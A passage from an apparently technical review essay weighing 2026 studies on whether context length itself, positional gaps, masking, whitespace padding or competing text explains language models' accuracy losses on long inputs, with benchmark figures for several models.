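The first three rows are in the same order as in the retrieval task. Of the 5.2 points lost with masked text, 1.6 were also lost when the text was visible, leaving 3.6 points attributable to the mask. That difference is uncertain, because if each score comes from 1,000 questions, as in the 30,000-token experiment, each has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Comparing answers to the same questions could give a narrower interval for the difference, but Liu does not report one.

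The large loss with whitespace is a problem for Du and colleagues, who chose whitespace because it carries so little information. Thousands of spaces in a row are unusual, and the model may respond badly to them for the same reason it responds badly to mask symbols. Whitespace had no such effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, so the effect depends on the amount of whitespace.

Llama lost 19.4 points on MMLU with whitespace before the evidence. This placement leaves no positional gap and does not move the evidence away from the question, so the result would be the best support for the claim that length alone hurts, except that the whitespace itself may have caused some or all of the loss. Repeating the test with ordinary, unrelated prose in place of the whitespace would show how much it contributed.

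The essay results show that the mask can't be the whole explanation. At 30,000 tokens, Llama lost 24.2 points on MMLU with the essays visible and 21.1 with the padding masked, while the order was reversed on Liu's retrieval task. Masking did more damage than visible essays in only two of the eight combinations of model and task, Llama on GSM8K and Llama on HumanEval, where the difference was only 2.4 points.

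Essays may distract a model more than random numbers do, so these losses don't isolate the effect of length either. But they occurred with readable text and no positional gap. Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning and that the gap alone may not explain the losses on MMLU at 30,000 tokens. The missing experiment would test one model on MMLU at that length, first with neutral prose visible and then with the same prose masked.

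### Competing text at a fixed length

Liu argues that long inputs fail mainly because some of their content competes with the evidence. To test this, Liu replaced the neutral filler with more statements like "The secret code of the river is 4821", with other codes and nouns from a list of 51. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Most of the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss on the five models was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats without such a conflict and between 1.38 and 3.24 nats with at least one.

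These figures exaggerate how badly the models use their input. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7310, nothing in the task seems to show which is right. A model that gave each code an equal chance would lose $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, even if it had read both sentences perfectly. With one conflicting statement at 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats, so about half of that loss could be unavoidable. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 conflicting codes on average, and an even split among 51 codes would account for 3.9 of the 4.76 nats that the model typically lost.

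A fairer test uses competing passages that don't contradict each other. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models one passage that contained the answer to a question and 19 that didn't. In one version, a search method had ranked all 19 as highly relevant to the question. In the other, the researchers replaced 15 of them with passages that ranked much lower. The two versions were nearly the same length, about 1,500 tokens.

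| Input | Phi-2, exact answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer passage only | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| With 19 highly ranked passages | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| With 4 highly ranked and 15 low-ranked passages | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Replacing the competing passages recovered 6.0 of the 28.0 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 points that Qwen had lost, although the interval for Qwen's gain included zero. On F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, the replacement recovered about 23% of each model's loss, and both gains were statistically significant.

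So competition matters at a fixed length, but swapping the passages left most of the damage in place. The remaining damage could come from the four highly ranked passages, from having to search through 20 passages, or from length. The gain in exact answers on Qwen also disappeared when the researchers used 80-word excerpts instead of 50-word ones.

### Larger models with visible padding

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with whitespace between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every VarSum problem and lost only 1.0 and 3.9 points on MMLU. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points while Gemini gained 6.2. Claude's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing would have scored higher, so many of Claude's answers were probably not in the expected form.

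*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from Chinese developers on GSM8K problems placed among worked solutions to other problems. When the target problem came last, accuracy was between 86% and 100% at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with no general decline as inputs grew longer. Moving the problem to the middle of a 64,000-token input reduced MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy from 96% to 8% but did not reduce DeepSeek-V3.2's.

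Moving the problem did not change the total length, so length alone can't explain that drop. The filler seems to have interfered with the task. Among the five models tested first, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched an answer from the filler, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the study could have missed a small effect of length.

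Another way to test length is to shorten a long input without removing anything the model needs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) did this with BABILong, which hides short factual sentences in text from books. Deleting irrelevant text to cut inputs to a quarter of their original length, where possible, raised the score from 0.196 to 0.279 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.325 to 0.429 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not improve significantly.

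In a second condition, Arjmandi cut the middle out of each input whether or not it was relevant. GPT-5.5's score then fell by 0.613, and the necessary facts remained in fewer than 1% of the shortened inputs. The effect of cutting the same share of text thus depended heavily on what was cut. Deleting the book text both shortens the input and reduces distraction, so either could explain the gains for Haiku and Sonnet. A quarter of the samples had no book text to delete, so the average probably understates the gain on the others.

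For Opus and GPT-5.5, these results suggest that length doesn't greatly reduce performance on this task, at least up to 32,000 tokens. Length could still reduce performance on problems that need long reasoning.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found in *Reasoning Shift* that putting a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before difficult problems could lower models' scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6%. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, all five models they tested lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points.

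The models also reasoned less. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% fewer reasoning tokens after the Shakespeare text. The models rarely mentioned the plays in their reasoning, and when they did, they dismissed them as irrelevant.

To test whether the extra text itself makes a model stop reasoning sooner, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed its last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no text before the problem and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text before it, although the earlier reasoning was identical. Even 128 irrelevant tokens raised the share to 26%, so some of the effect appears in inputs far too short to strain a model's handling of distant positions.
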